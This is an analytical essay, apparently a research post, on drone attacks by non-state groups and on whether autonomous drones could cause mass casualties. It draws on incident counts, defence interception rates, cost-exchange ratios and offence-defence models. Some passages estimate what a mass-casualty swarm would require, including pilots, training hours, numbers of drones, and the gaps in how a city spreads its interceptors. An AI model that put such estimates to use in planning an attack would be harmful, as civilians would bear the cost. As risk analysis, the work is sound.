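In September 2023 the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM bombed a militia camp in central Mali from a drone. This was the first documented drone strike by an armed group in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) counts 245 incidents between then and July 2026 in seven countries in and around the Sahel. More than two thirds hit fixed positions such as army bases and militia camps. The paper gives no total for deaths but describes the damage as often minimal.

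Other counts are much lower. ADF Magazine, a US military publication about African security, reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents across Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports that ACLED links JNIM to more than 100 cases in three years, and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), the main jihadist group in north-eastern Nigeria, to only 16 since 2014. Ten of those 16 were attacks and six were intelligence gathering. All of these counts probably miss attacks, because remote areas have few reporters and armies don't like to publicise their losses, but they all show that drone use has risen quickly.

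In late October 2025, for example, the jihadist group ISWAP attacked four Nigerian positions at the same time, using armed drones to support fighters on the ground. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that the attackers killed five soldiers and burned a base before the army drove them back and killed 50 of them. Armies tend to exaggerate enemy losses, but even if only 20 attackers died, ISWAP would still have lost four times as many people as it killed.

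When drones are only one part of an assault, it is usually impossible to say how many deaths they caused. Solano's list of drone attacks includes a JNIM assault on a Malian base at Boulikessi that killed more than 100 soldiers, but a large ground force took part and probably did most of the killing. After Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the main air base in Niger's capital in January 2026, sources disagreed about whether the drones had been used for strikes or only for surveillance.

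On 11 March 2026, the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist movement in northern Mali, sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport, the largest drone attack by an armed group in the region. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of them. Satellite pictures taken the next day showed no major damage.

Drones account for a small part of the violence in the region. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Ten African Security Trends from 2025 in Graphics* (2026) links militant Islamist groups to 22,307 deaths from all weapons in Africa in a year. Donati's *Islamist militants show 'unprecedented coordination' in Burkina Faso attacks* (2026) reports that JNIM claimed nearly 800 attacks in Burkina Faso and Mali in 2025, more than three times the number of drone incidents that Lyammouri and Milnes found for all groups in almost three years.

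Nate Allen's *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (2026), an Africa Center study, concludes that accessible drones have given non-state groups an advantage. This is plausible if it means that these groups are stronger than they used to be, since a group that had no aircraft can now bomb an army base. But governments have been buying drones too, and usually bigger ones. Drone strikes in Africa by all users rose from 31 in 2020 to 484 in 2024, and deaths from them rose from 69 to 1,176, according to Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises*.

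### Where drones have killed on a large scale

Drones have already caused mass harm in Sudan. UN figures, reported by the Australian broadcaster ABC and cited by Alsaidi, show that 2,230 civilians were killed there between January and late November 2026, nearly three quarters of them (about 1,650) by drones. The total doesn't separate the army's victims from those of its enemy, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary organisation that began as an arm of the state. Both have foreign backers. The Africa Center describes the United Arab Emirates and Russia as the RSF's key sponsors, though the Emirates deny arming it. In September 2025, an RSF drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher killed more than 70 people.

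Short-range drones killed 89 civilians and injured 588 in Ukraine in June 2026, the highest monthly figures UN monitors have recorded, according to ASIS International's *Short Range High Impact Drones*. Most of the drones are FPV models of a kind that a group could assemble. The Russian army carries out many of these attacks, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says observers have called its pursuit of civilians near the front a "human safari". The UN monitors try to verify each casualty, which makes their figures reliable but too low, especially for occupied areas that they can't visit.

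Faine Greenwood, who studies civilian uses of drones, has been mapping small-drone attacks on civilians around the world. Greenwood (2026), in *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?*, says these attacks have become "exponentially more common since early 2024". The map draws on open sources, including videos that the attackers post themselves, so it covers Ukraine, where both armies post constantly, much better than places where nobody films or the internet is down. It also includes attacks by any side, so the rise shows how people now fight wars and is only indirect evidence about small groups.

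The wars in Sudan and Ukraine show that cheap drones can kill large numbers of civilians if someone launches enough of them for long enough. In both wars, the forces able to do this have been armies or groups that get their weapons from an army.

### Which of the groups were independent?

| Group | Government support | Main drones |
|---|---|---|
| Houthis, Hamas, Hezbollah | Iran | Long-range attack drones that Iran supplied or designed, plus cheaper types |
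| Rapid Support Forces, Sudan | United Arab Emirates (which denies it) and Russia | Military drones |
| Azawad Liberation Front, Mali | No confirmed sponsor; possible Ukrainian help | FPV drones and converted surveillance drones |
| Islamic State, JNIM, ISWAP | None known | Quadcopters from shops, some FPV drones |
| Mexican cartels, Colombian rebels | None known to supply drones | Quadcopters from shops, some FPV drones |

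The Azawad Liberation Front is the hardest group to classify as independent or state-backed. Lyammouri and Milnes rank it among the most advanced non-state drone users in the world and say that no state sponsors it. But in August 2024 Mali cut diplomatic ties with Ukraine after a Ukrainian official hinted that his country had given the rebels useful information. Ukraine denied involvement. allAfrica's analysis says that African armies and armed groups in general appear to be acquiring Ukrainian know-how. If Ukraine did help the Front, the most advanced group in the Sahel would be a weaker example of what rebels can do alone.

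The jihadists seem to have managed mostly by themselves. Don Rassler, a terrorism researcher at West Point, calls their innovations "mostly homegrown" in ADF Magazine's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026) and says they can learn what they need from social media posts about Ukraine. But none of the groups in the table is small. The jihadists and the larger cartels have thousands of members, and they have territory or smuggling income. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons* suggests that a group's drones depend on its outside support, the territory it controls and its members' technical knowledge. A cell of ten people in a city would have no territory and probably no sponsor.

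Attacks by individuals and small cells have been rare and have killed very few people. In 2019 an American, Jason Muzzicato, used a DJI drone to drop homemade bombs on his ex-girlfriend's house, but killed nobody. *Moving Targets* calls it surprising that such attacks haven't been more common, given how many people own drones. This suggests that something other than access to drones has been holding people back.

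One possible exception to this mild record is the October 2023 drone bombing of a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, which killed at least 89 people. No group has claimed responsibility. The government blamed foreign-backed rebels. This is likely but unproven, and most of the rebel organisations then in range controlled territory and had thousands of fighters.

### What the Spiderweb raid took

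On 1 June 2025, in a raid it called Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with FPV drones that trucks had carried close to the bases. Some of the bases were thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine said that 117 drones had hit 41 aircraft and done about $7 billion of damage. American officials thought the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. The drones probably cost more than the simplest $500 models, but even at $5,000 each, all 117 would have cost less than $600,000, a tiny fraction of the price of one bomber.

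The raid depended on much more than cheap drones, so it doesn't show that almost anyone can now cripple an air force. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, spent more than 18 months preparing it. If, purely for illustration, 50 people worked on the raid for that long at $20,000 a year, their pay would come to $1.5 million, about 25 times the cost of the drones at $500 each. The SBU also had state intelligence about the targets and, unlike a terrorist cell, could plan at home without fear of arrest.

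*Moving Targets* describes an operation like Spiderweb as "highly ambitious" for a terrorist group, but adds that all the elements are easy to get and that a smaller attack on a less protected target would take far less effort. Both points seem right. A group doesn't need 18 months to fly one drone at one target, but doing it a hundred times at once is hard, and Spiderweb was so destructive because of that scale.

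The attack at Gao suggests that this isn't peculiar to Ukraine. It took 18 pilots to fly 25 drones. Using Ukrainian training data, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the attack required about 8,600 hours of pilot training, a wider team of about 54 people and 180 practice drones. The training comes to about 480 hours per pilot, or 12 weeks of full-time work. At $500 each, the practice drones would have cost $90,000 and the 25 in the attack $12,500. These estimates are rough, since the rebels may have trained less than Ukrainians do, and the result at Gao is consistent with that. Even if the estimates are double the true figures, most of the money was spent, and nearly all of the people were needed, before the attack. Self-flying drones could reduce the need for pilots.

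### Deaths per attack

| Record | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state drone attacks worldwide to 2020 (Tilley and colleagues) | 173 | 92 | 0.53 |
| Mexico, 2021 to 2025 (Doctor and colleagues) | 221 | 77 | 0.35 |
| Colombia, January to May 2026 (UN figures in Libreta de Apuntes) | 121 | 21 | 0.17 |
| All drone strikes in Africa in 2024, including governments' (Modern War Institute) | 484 | 1,176 | 2.4 |

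The top three records don't overlap, and together they cover 515 attacks and 190 deaths. That is about a fifth of the thousand deaths that would count as mass harm in a single campaign. At the same average number of deaths per attack, it would take around 2,700 attacks to kill a thousand people. Colombian groups carried out 358 attacks in roughly the first eleven months of 2026. If they kept up that pace, and each attack killed as many people on average as those in the UN's figures, they would take about 15 years to kill a thousand people.

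Other weapons kill more people per attack than drones do. Attacks of all kinds in the Global Terrorism Database kill roughly two people on average, about four times the average for drone attacks. The gap is even wider for the worst attacks. A truck bomb in Mogadishu killed nearly 600 people in October 2017, and a man who drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice killed 86 in 2016. The deadliest shootings by lone gunmen with factory-made weapons have killed 50 to 80 people. In February 2026, militants on the ground killed nearly 80 soldiers and militiamen in an attack on a base in Titao, Burkina Faso. On the day of the disputed helicopter attack in Colombia, a car bomb in Cali killed six people, while drones killed fewer than 24 in the whole country during five months of the next year.

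This comparison somewhat understates the harm drones can do. Groups often use them against soldiers in trenches, who are harder to kill than a crowd, and sometimes only to frighten or watch people. The attack in Homs shows what can happen when drones do reach a crowd. Still, the jihadists and cartels have used them hundreds of times, often against people with no real defence. Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of their 245 cases, so good defences can't explain why the attacks usually did little damage. They probably did little damage because small drones carry small weapons and these groups don't have many drones. The footage Azawad rebels released of their joint offensive with jihadists, which seized parts of the Malian town of Kidal in April 2026, showed only four drone strikes. Lyammouri and Milnes think the number of drones now limits these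 groups more than skill does, and that they would need a state sponsor or an industry of their own to overcome that limit.

No independent group is known to have caused mass harm with drones, though several that use drones have caused it by other means. The closest case involving rebels without a clear sponsor was in Myanmar in August 2024, when drones and artillery killed Rohingya civilians trying to flee to Bangladesh. Activists put the death toll as high as 200. Survivors blamed the Arakan Army, a rebel force with tens of thousands of fighters, which denied responsibility.

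### What drones have changed

Drones have mattered more for letting armed groups attack places their fighters can't reach and for putting fewer of those fighters at risk. Lawfare reports that the Azawad rebels have hit the control stations of Mali's own Turkish-made military drones, in one case inside a fenced compound, and used drones in an operation that brought down an army helicopter. Islamic State's branch in Nigeria has often lost large numbers of its own men in raids on bases, but a drone pilot can attack the same bases from several kilometres away.

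Surveillance by drone may matter as much as the attacks. Al-Shabaab, the Somali jihadist group, still uses drones mainly for surveillance. A commander who can see how many soldiers are in a camp, and when they leave it, can kill more people with the guns he already has. These deaths never appear in the drone statistics, so the figures above understate what drones contribute by an unknown amount.

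Drones have also changed life for people who are never hit. According to Briefly, residents of Cauca and Catatumbo, the worst affected parts of Colombia, run for cover when they hear a drone's hum. This effect doesn't require many deaths, which suits groups that want to control a population more than destroy it. Drones also film their own attacks, so a strike that does little damage can still make good propaganda.

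Drones have come closest to causing mass harm without many deaths when they have attacked infrastructure. The damage from Abqaiq and Spiderweb was very large relative to the number of people killed. American regulators value a life at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a thousand deaths would be equivalent to at least $10 billion in damage. Ukraine's estimate for Spiderweb is about two thirds of that. A state carried out Spiderweb, and a state probably carried out the Abqaiq attack too. Independent groups have mostly hit army bases, but Lyammouri and Milnes expect those in the Sahel to use the same methods against mines, pipelines and transport, where one successful strike could cost far more than the drone and the pilot's training combined.

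## Could drones kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction?

A pilot can fly only one FPV drone at a time, so a group can't have more drones in the air at once than it has pilots. The Azawad rebels used 18 pilots for the 25 drones they sent against the camp at Gao. At that ratio, an attack with 1,000 drones would need 720 pilots, more people than any small group has. Training them for about 480 hours each would take a combined total of more than 160 years of full-time work. Pilots could fly several drones one after another, but the attack would then last longer, and people would have time to take shelter.

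Autonomy would remove this limit. If software did all of a pilot's work, one person could launch as many drones as the group had prepared. Drones can already attack fixed targets, such as power stations, without a pilot. The crew of a Shahed programs in its destination before launch, as the Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US* explains. But people move, so a drone meant to kill them has to find them first, and until recently that took a pilot.

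### Russell's argument about scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this difference could turn drones into weapons of mass destruction. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), he treats small and large numbers of drones separately. He sees no obvious way to stop people making a few autonomous weapons at home, but thinks these would be about as dangerous as a few piloted ones. He expects either kind to raise casualties in "atrocity" attacks from tens to hundreds. Autonomous weapons might make assassination more of a problem, he thinks, because they would have no radio link to jam or trace.

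He is much more worried about large numbers. A small terrorist group can use only a few piloted weapons, but it could use a very large number of autonomous ones because they don't need pilots. He thinks swarms could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions. Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who studies drone swarms and terrorism, also counts armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction.

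Software adds to the worry because copying it costs almost nothing. Good engineers may take years to write the first program that can find and attack people, but later users would only need a copy of the file. Russell thinks that once somebody has adapted commercial drone software for killing, it will inevitably spread around the world. He also points out that entertainment companies already fly more than 3,000 small drones at once in displays. These displays show that a few people can keep thousands of drones in the air, but an attack would require more, since display drones follow preplanned paths and nobody is trying to stop them.

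Pilots are also only one constraint on an attack. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that drones are vulnerable and need costly equipment and trained operators. Autonomy would address only the last of these problems. Most of the people behind the attack at Gao weren't pilots. If Lyammouri and Milnes are right that armed groups in the Sahel now lack drones more than skill, autonomy wouldn't help those groups much until they got more drones.

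However, a group can spread all the work except the flying over time. Suppose, for illustration, that one person needs a day to prepare a drone. Ten people could then prepare a thousand in about five months, but flying them all at once would still take a thousand pilots. Russell therefore seems right that autonomy would greatly raise the maximum size of an attack. How close a small group could come to that maximum would depend on how many working drones it could collect before somebody noticed.

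### Attackers who don't care whom they hit

Russell was writing about weapons he expected people to build. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, Felix Choussat's 2026 essay for the newsletter AI Frontiers, makes the stronger claim that the technology is essentially here. Its main points are that indiscriminate attackers need less autonomy in their drones than armies do, that the parts are ordinary consumer goods, and that jamming doesn't work on a drone that guides itself.

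An army's drones have to tell an enemy from a camouflaged friend, find the weak points of armoured vehicles, and work together. Choussat accepts that for now only people can do some of this. But an attacker willing to kill indiscriminately needs none of these abilities, and could use software far too crude for an army.

The essay's most convincing argument is that a terrorist group attacking a city wouldn't have to avoid killing its own soldiers, which armies put a great deal of effort into. The group would still need software that worked reliably outside a laboratory. A bad mistake by one pilot loses one drone, but a software fault affects every drone that uses the program, so the whole attack may fail if the program can't cope with that day's weather. The group would have to test for this, and it couldn't do so openly.

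Consumer parts are hard to control. Choussat notes that sanctions haven't kept chips out of Russia's weapons. But getting parts is far easier than building thousands of weapons that work, as printed guns showed on a much smaller scale. People who replied to the essay called this a hard engineering problem that would take many rounds of testing. They pointed out that terrorist groups have few first-rate engineers, that intelligence services watch them closely, and that large, expensive projects are difficult to keep secret.

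The argument about jamming is partly correct, because a jammer that cuts the link between a drone and its pilot can't stop a drone that has no pilot. But many drones rely on satellite signals to navigate, and jammers can block those too. The other kinds of defence don't depend on the drone having a radio link.

A small group would also need a large number of drones. By Choussat's figures, about 75 per cent of drones made today never reach their targets. If autonomous drones did no better, and each one that got through killed one person, killing a thousand people would take 4,000 drones. The attacker would probably need more, since recorded drone attacks have killed fewer than one person each on average. At $500 each, 4,000 drones would cost $2 million, which a rich cartel could easily afford, but that is a lot of drones to buy, move and store. Critics of the essay expect customs officers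 or the police to notice shipments and teams of that size, and governments to tighten their controls after the first discovery. Unlike uranium, drones are legal goods, so this protection works only if somebody is looking out for unusual orders. Autonomy would also weaken it somewhat, because a team without pilots is smaller and harder to find.

Choussat expects the first users to be mostly governments. He thinks that in the near term autonomous drones will be most useful to "rogue actors" that want a new way to deter stronger enemies. Chemical weapons are hard to spread over a whole city, and a disease can spread back to the country that released it, but he thinks a swarm could threaten a city and stay inside it. Kallenborn agrees that swarms could kill many people but expects them to be a poor strategic deterrent. That seems plausible, because an enemy that knows about a swarm can spend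 years preparing for it. Some of the essay's critics think that weak states would want swarms so that they could threaten retaliation, and that state-backed groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis are much more capable of building them than ordinary terrorists are. These groups hold territory that an enemy could strike in return, which gives them a reason to be careful.

A small group would therefore be most likely to get thousands of autonomous drones from a state. Choussat thinks that once large armies mass-produce them, there will be plenty to smuggle or pass on to allies. This has happened with simpler drones. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), an American pressure group, lists the Houthis, Hezbollah and Iraqi militias among those that now have the Shahed design. Russell gives the example of the Kargu, a Turkish drone whose maker claimed that it could attack autonomously.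 According to the UN, Kargus reached non-state forces in Libya, which used them in 2020 despite an arms embargo. But all these recipients were large armed forces with foreign backers. A government would take a much bigger risk by giving a terrorist cell thousands of weapons that attack people at random, since the victims' government would try hard to trace them.

The essay's title also makes a stronger claim than its forecast. Choussat expects cheap swarms of killer drones to become available to everyone eventually, but leaves open whether that takes 5, 10 or 15 years. His critics doubt that a small group could build thousands of autonomous drones, though few would deny that a good engineer could build a single crude one today.

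### Autonomy in combat by late 2026

Russia and Ukraine both use drones with some autonomy, but reports conflict on whether any drone in the war is fully autonomous. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that navigates, detects, selects and strikes targets without a human pilot. Based on more than a dozen interviews, it concludes that none exist yet. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, and says that human oversight remains critical when Ukrainian forces decide whether to attack. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) reports that both countries have used drones that can navigate, recognise targets and guide themselves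 to them. She thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years.

However, Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* describes two Russian drones that already sound fully autonomous. Frontliner says the V2U, which Ukrainian forces intercepted near Pokrovsk in October 2025, identifies and selects targets independently, and the newer Geran-4 detects and strikes targets on its own.

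Part of this disagreement is probably about definitions. Examining a captured drone can also show what its software can do without showing how often the Russians let it choose a target, or how often it chose correctly. The safest reading is that software that recognises a target and steers towards it is now common, and that software that also picks the target has appeared in combat, though its reliability is unknown. None of these reports describes a large swarm that finds its own targets and divides them among its drones.

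The more of the flight that software takes over, the less drones depend on pilots. On many drones, the software controls only the last stretch, after a pilot has found the target. Each drone still needs a pilot for most of its flight, but the pilot needs less skill, which shortens training but hardly changes the number of pilots needed. A drone that chose its own targets would reduce both the training and the number of pilots.

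Ukraine already uses AI to fly drones at targets and to help plan operations, according to *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder). *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports a warning from President Zelensky that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. But the two countries at war have large arms industries and learn from thousands of flights a month. A small group might one day get a copy of their software, but it would have much less chance to find out why the software wasn't working.

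### How well defences work

Defenders have several ways to stop a drone. Jammers cut its radio link or block its satellite signals. Guns are cheap to fire but have a short range. Interceptor drones chase the attacking drone and destroy it in the air. Nets catch drones or screen a building or road from them. Directed-energy weapons burn the drone with a laser or disable its electronics with microwaves. Missiles usually reach furthest and cost the most. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says that no single defence is enough, so armies use several in layers.

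Ukraine provides the best figures on interception, nearly all of them for long-range one-way attack drones. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026. Interceptor drones were an important reason for Ukraine's success that spring. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May, and that Russia then launched noticeably fewer. But Russia was preparing faster, jet-powered drones. It launched around 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the gap between launches and interceptions widened again.

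| 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Propeller and other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | about 55% | no figure |
| October | 66% | 89% |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% |
| Early December | at least 80% | 95 to 100% |

The September and December figures come from Ukraine's president and its commander-in-chief, as reported by Fenbert (2026) in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. The October figures come from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, and the November figures from Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. All of them originate with the Ukrainian government, which wants its defences to look good, and the categories may differ slightly. Still, the improvement is large and each figure is consistent with the one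 before.

The improvement was smaller for people on the ground than the percentages suggest. Russia launched 2,730 jet-powered drones in September, so if Ukraine stopped 55 per cent, about 1,230 got past. In the late November week, by Vivdych's count, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255, or about 1,100 a month at that rate. The share that got past roughly halved, but the number fell by only about a tenth because Russia was launching so many more. Fenbert also reports that, by the UN's count, 95 per cent more civilians died in October 2026 than in October 2025, though ballistic missiles caused some of that increase.

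These figures are a poor guide to how a city at peace would cope with a small group. The group couldn't launch thousands of long-range drones a month, but most cities also lack Ukraine's radar, fighter jets and nearly five years of practice. Ukraine's F-16s account for 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones it shoots down. Ukraine also has time to prepare while drones cross the country, whereas a small drone that takes off nearby gives far less warning. Choussat adds that buildings block the defenders' view, and that anything they fire over a crowded city may hurt people below.

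Choussat compares the way drones adapt to defences to the way bacteria become resistant when doctors overuse antibiotics. The jet-powered drones fit this comparison well. But Russia could adapt because it launched thousands of drones, saw which ones failed and had factories to build something better. A small group that attacks only once can't use what it learns from failure. It would have to wait for an army to find a way past the defences and then obtain the army's solution.

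### What it costs to stop a drone

Even a defence that works can be too expensive to keep up. The usual measure of this is the cost-exchange ratio:

cost-exchange ratio = what the defender spends to stop a weapon ÷ what the attacker spent on it

A Shahed-136 costs Iran roughly $20,000 to $50,000, according to NPR's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026). Peter Mitchell, a US Army air-defence officer writing for the Modern War Institute, puts the price of the latest Patriot missile at $4 million. If a drone costs $35,000, the midpoint of NPR's range, and one missile stops it, the defender spends about $114 for every dollar the attacker spends. The Oman Observer reports that American practice is to fire at least two missiles at each target, which at least doubles the defender's spending.

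| Fired at one $35,000 drone | Defender's cost | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two Patriot missiles | $8,000,000 | 229 |
| One Patriot missile | $4,000,000 | 114 |
| Two interceptor drones | $40,000 | 1.1 |
| One interceptor drone | $20,000 | 0.6 |

The lower rows use the price of the Merops interceptor drone, which is just under $20,000 according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A cheaper interceptor can therefore reverse the advantage without any change in the attacking drone. Directed-energy weapons could be cheaper still, at less than $10 a shot according to Mitchell. That figure excludes the price of the laser, which a city has to buy even if it never fires it.

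Mitchell argues that a defender deciding whether to shoot should make the comparison "between the interceptor and the loss it prevents", not between the prices of the interceptor and the drone. His example is a $4 million missile that protects a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew. The same reasoning applies to civilians. If a life is worth about $10 million, as American regulators assume, a $4 million missile is worth firing whenever it has more than a 40 per cent chance of saving a life.

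Much also depends on how much each side can spend. If a group spent all its money, $1 million, on 28 Shahed-type drones and the United States fired two Patriots at each, the missiles would cost $224 million. That is 224 times what the group spent, but the United States could afford it, since it is only about 0.02 per cent of the budget of what Fortune (2026) calls an almost trillion-dollar military.

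If a government launched 5,000 such drones, they would cost it $175 million, and stopping them in the same way would take 10,000 missiles costing $40 billion. That would be impossible, because the manufacturer delivered only 620 of these missiles in 2025, a record according to The News, and 10,000 would be 16 years' output at that rate. American officials had a similar worry during the 2026 war with Iran. WHMI cites a report that American, Israeli and allied forces intercepted more than 90 per cent of Iran's missiles and drones, yet within weeks, NPR reported, there were signs that the United States might run out of interceptors before Iran ran out of drones. The cost-exchange ratio is most informative in a long war like that one, where each side is trying to exhaust the other, and few small groups could fight such a war.

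The ratio also understates the attacker's costs because it counts only the drone that the defender stopped. If defenders stop 80 per cent of drones, an attacker has to launch five on average for each one that gets through. At 90 per cent it takes ten, and at 95 per cent it takes twenty. Going from 90 to 95 per cent therefore doubles the attacker's cost, while going from 50 to 55 per cent adds only about 11 per cent. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia spends about $350,000 on Shahed-type drones for each target it hits, or ten times the $35,000 price of one drone. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance puts the price of the Russian version at about $70,000 in 2025, in which case $350,000 would be five times the price of one drone.

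### Defending a city with many possible targets

All these calculations assume that the defender has an interceptor in the right place. But the attacker chooses where to strike, and a city has many places where people gather. Autonomy could help either side. *Swords and Shields*, an article on autonomous weapons in a Georgetown University journal, says the overall effect of autonomy is unclear and will depend on which uses matter most.

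Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more, even if neither side's weapons improve. Writers on the subject often give this balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1, and $6 million should beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest counterexample is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value.

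They find that in some kinds of conflict, extra spending on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low levels of spending the defender leaves gaps, and a larger attacking force can exploit more of them. Eventually the defender can cover every point fully, and after that extra attackers achieve nothing. This requires that full coverage of a point is enough to stop an attack there, and that the defender can cover every point.

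They doubt that missile defence works like this. In one standard model, the expected number of missiles that hit is:

hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose defenders have one interceptor for each attacking missile, each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that isn't stopped hits its target. On average, 20 missiles hit in an attack of 100, and 200 hit in an attack of 1,000. The number of hits grows with the size of the attack even though the defence stops the same share of missiles. To prevent this, defenders would need so many interceptors in the air that they would probably get in one another's way.

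Defensive drones might be able to stop a swarm attack, because they can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it "plausible but far from certain" that large numbers would eventually favour the defender. They wrote in 2019, when drone swarm attacks were speculative, and were considering the defence of a single target.

Their model of a ground invasion is easier to apply to a city. Imagine 100 places to protect, and suppose that at most 20 drones can attack one place at the same time. Each defending drone can stop one attacker. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its drones evenly, while the attacker concentrates 20 on each place it chooses. If both sides have the same number of drones, the result is:

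| Drones on each side | Defending drones at each place | Places attacked | Attacking drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 95 |
| 500 | 5 | 25 | 375 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 75 | 375 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 0 |

When attackers and a city have equal numbers of drones, the city fares worse as both fleets grow to 1,000. Beyond that it fares better, and at 2,000 each, no attacking drones get through. A city that stopped buying defending drones at 500 because attackers had kept pace would be only halfway to the point where its outcome starts to improve.

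A small group with only 20 drones, however, can send them all to one place, and the city still needs 2,000 to be sure of stopping them. That is a hundred defending drones for each attacking one, and the cost-exchange ratio leaves out the 1,980 that are never used. The model exaggerates the defender's disadvantage, since real defenders can move drones between nearby places and give more protection to a stadium than to a quiet street. But it also assumes that every interceptor hits, which favours the defence.

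At $20,000 each, 2,000 interceptors would cost $40 million, which a rich city could afford. The crews would cost more. If one person could look after ten interceptors, 200 people would have to be on duty at a time, and covering every hour of the week would take about 840 staff. At $80,000 a year each, they would cost about $67 million a year. Staffing limits the defender as it limits attackers who rely on pilots, and autonomy could ease the problem for both. But the city would have to keep its system ready for years without knowing whether an attack would ever come, and replace it whenever a new kind of drone made it obsolete. In Ukraine, the interceptors that had gained an advantage by May were falling behind by July.

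## Why have so few groups carried out mass killing?

Attacks that kill a thousand people are still extremely rare, even though armed groups have had guns, explosives and vehicles for generations and hobby drones for more than ten years. A city that buys 2,000 interceptors may therefore never use them. Cheaper weapons should change little if these attacks are rare because hardly anyone wants to carry one out, but they could change a great deal if the people who want to can't.

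### A model with four numbers

A simple model separates the two possibilities:

expected successes per year = population × share willing × share of the willing who are able × chance that an attempt succeeds

As a hypothetical example, suppose that one person in ten million is willing, meaning that they would attempt a mass killing in a given year if they had the means. That makes 800 willing people in a world of 8 billion. Suppose also that one person in 10,000 is able to make such an attempt, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. If ability is as common among the willing as among everyone else, there would be 0.008 successes a year, or one every 125 years.

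If a new tool made this ability a hundred times more common, the number of people in the world who have it would rise from 800,000 to 80 million. The effect on mass killing would depend on who those people were.

| Who gains the ability | Share of the willing who are able, before and after | Average time between successes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally, from an equal start | 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100 | 125 years, then 15 months |
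| Everyone equally, but the willing start a hundred times less able and stay that far behind | 1 in 1,000,000, then 1 in 10,000 | 12,500 years, then 125 years |
| The willing start a hundred times less able and catch up | 1 in 1,000,000, then 1 in 100 | 12,500 years, then 15 months |
| Only people who aren't willing | 1 in 1,000,000 both times | 12,500 years both times |

The same hundredfold rise makes attacks ten thousand times more frequent in the third row and no more frequent in the fourth. The increase is also limited by how many willing people can't yet get the weapon. If half of them already can, as is probably true of knives and cars, making it easier to get can at most double the number of attacks.

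The model treats willingness as fixed, which it isn't. People seldom make serious plans to do something they think is impossible, so an easier weapon may lead some people to plan attacks they otherwise wouldn't have. A successful attack may also inspire imitators.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies a more detailed model of this kind to a scenario in which a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. He counts about 150,000 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, 20 million people with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others who might have the money to try. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of the science graduates to make a dangerous virus, and also helps with planning the attack. The number of people who could do it rises about elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises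 only about sevenfold, from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent, because he assumes that the newly able are less likely to try than trained biologists. His range for the 1 per cent estimate runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for forecasting.

### What the databases show

The Global Terrorism Database lists about 180,000 attacks between 1970 and 2017. About half killed nobody, and nearly a quarter killed one person. Attackers used explosives in about half of all cases and firearms in about a third. They used chemical, biological or radiological weapons in fewer than 400, or about one in 500.

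The average of roughly two deaths per attack hides a very uneven distribution. In 2007 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset and two colleagues found that severe attacks roughly follow a power law:

share of attacks that kill at least x people ∝ x^(−1.4)

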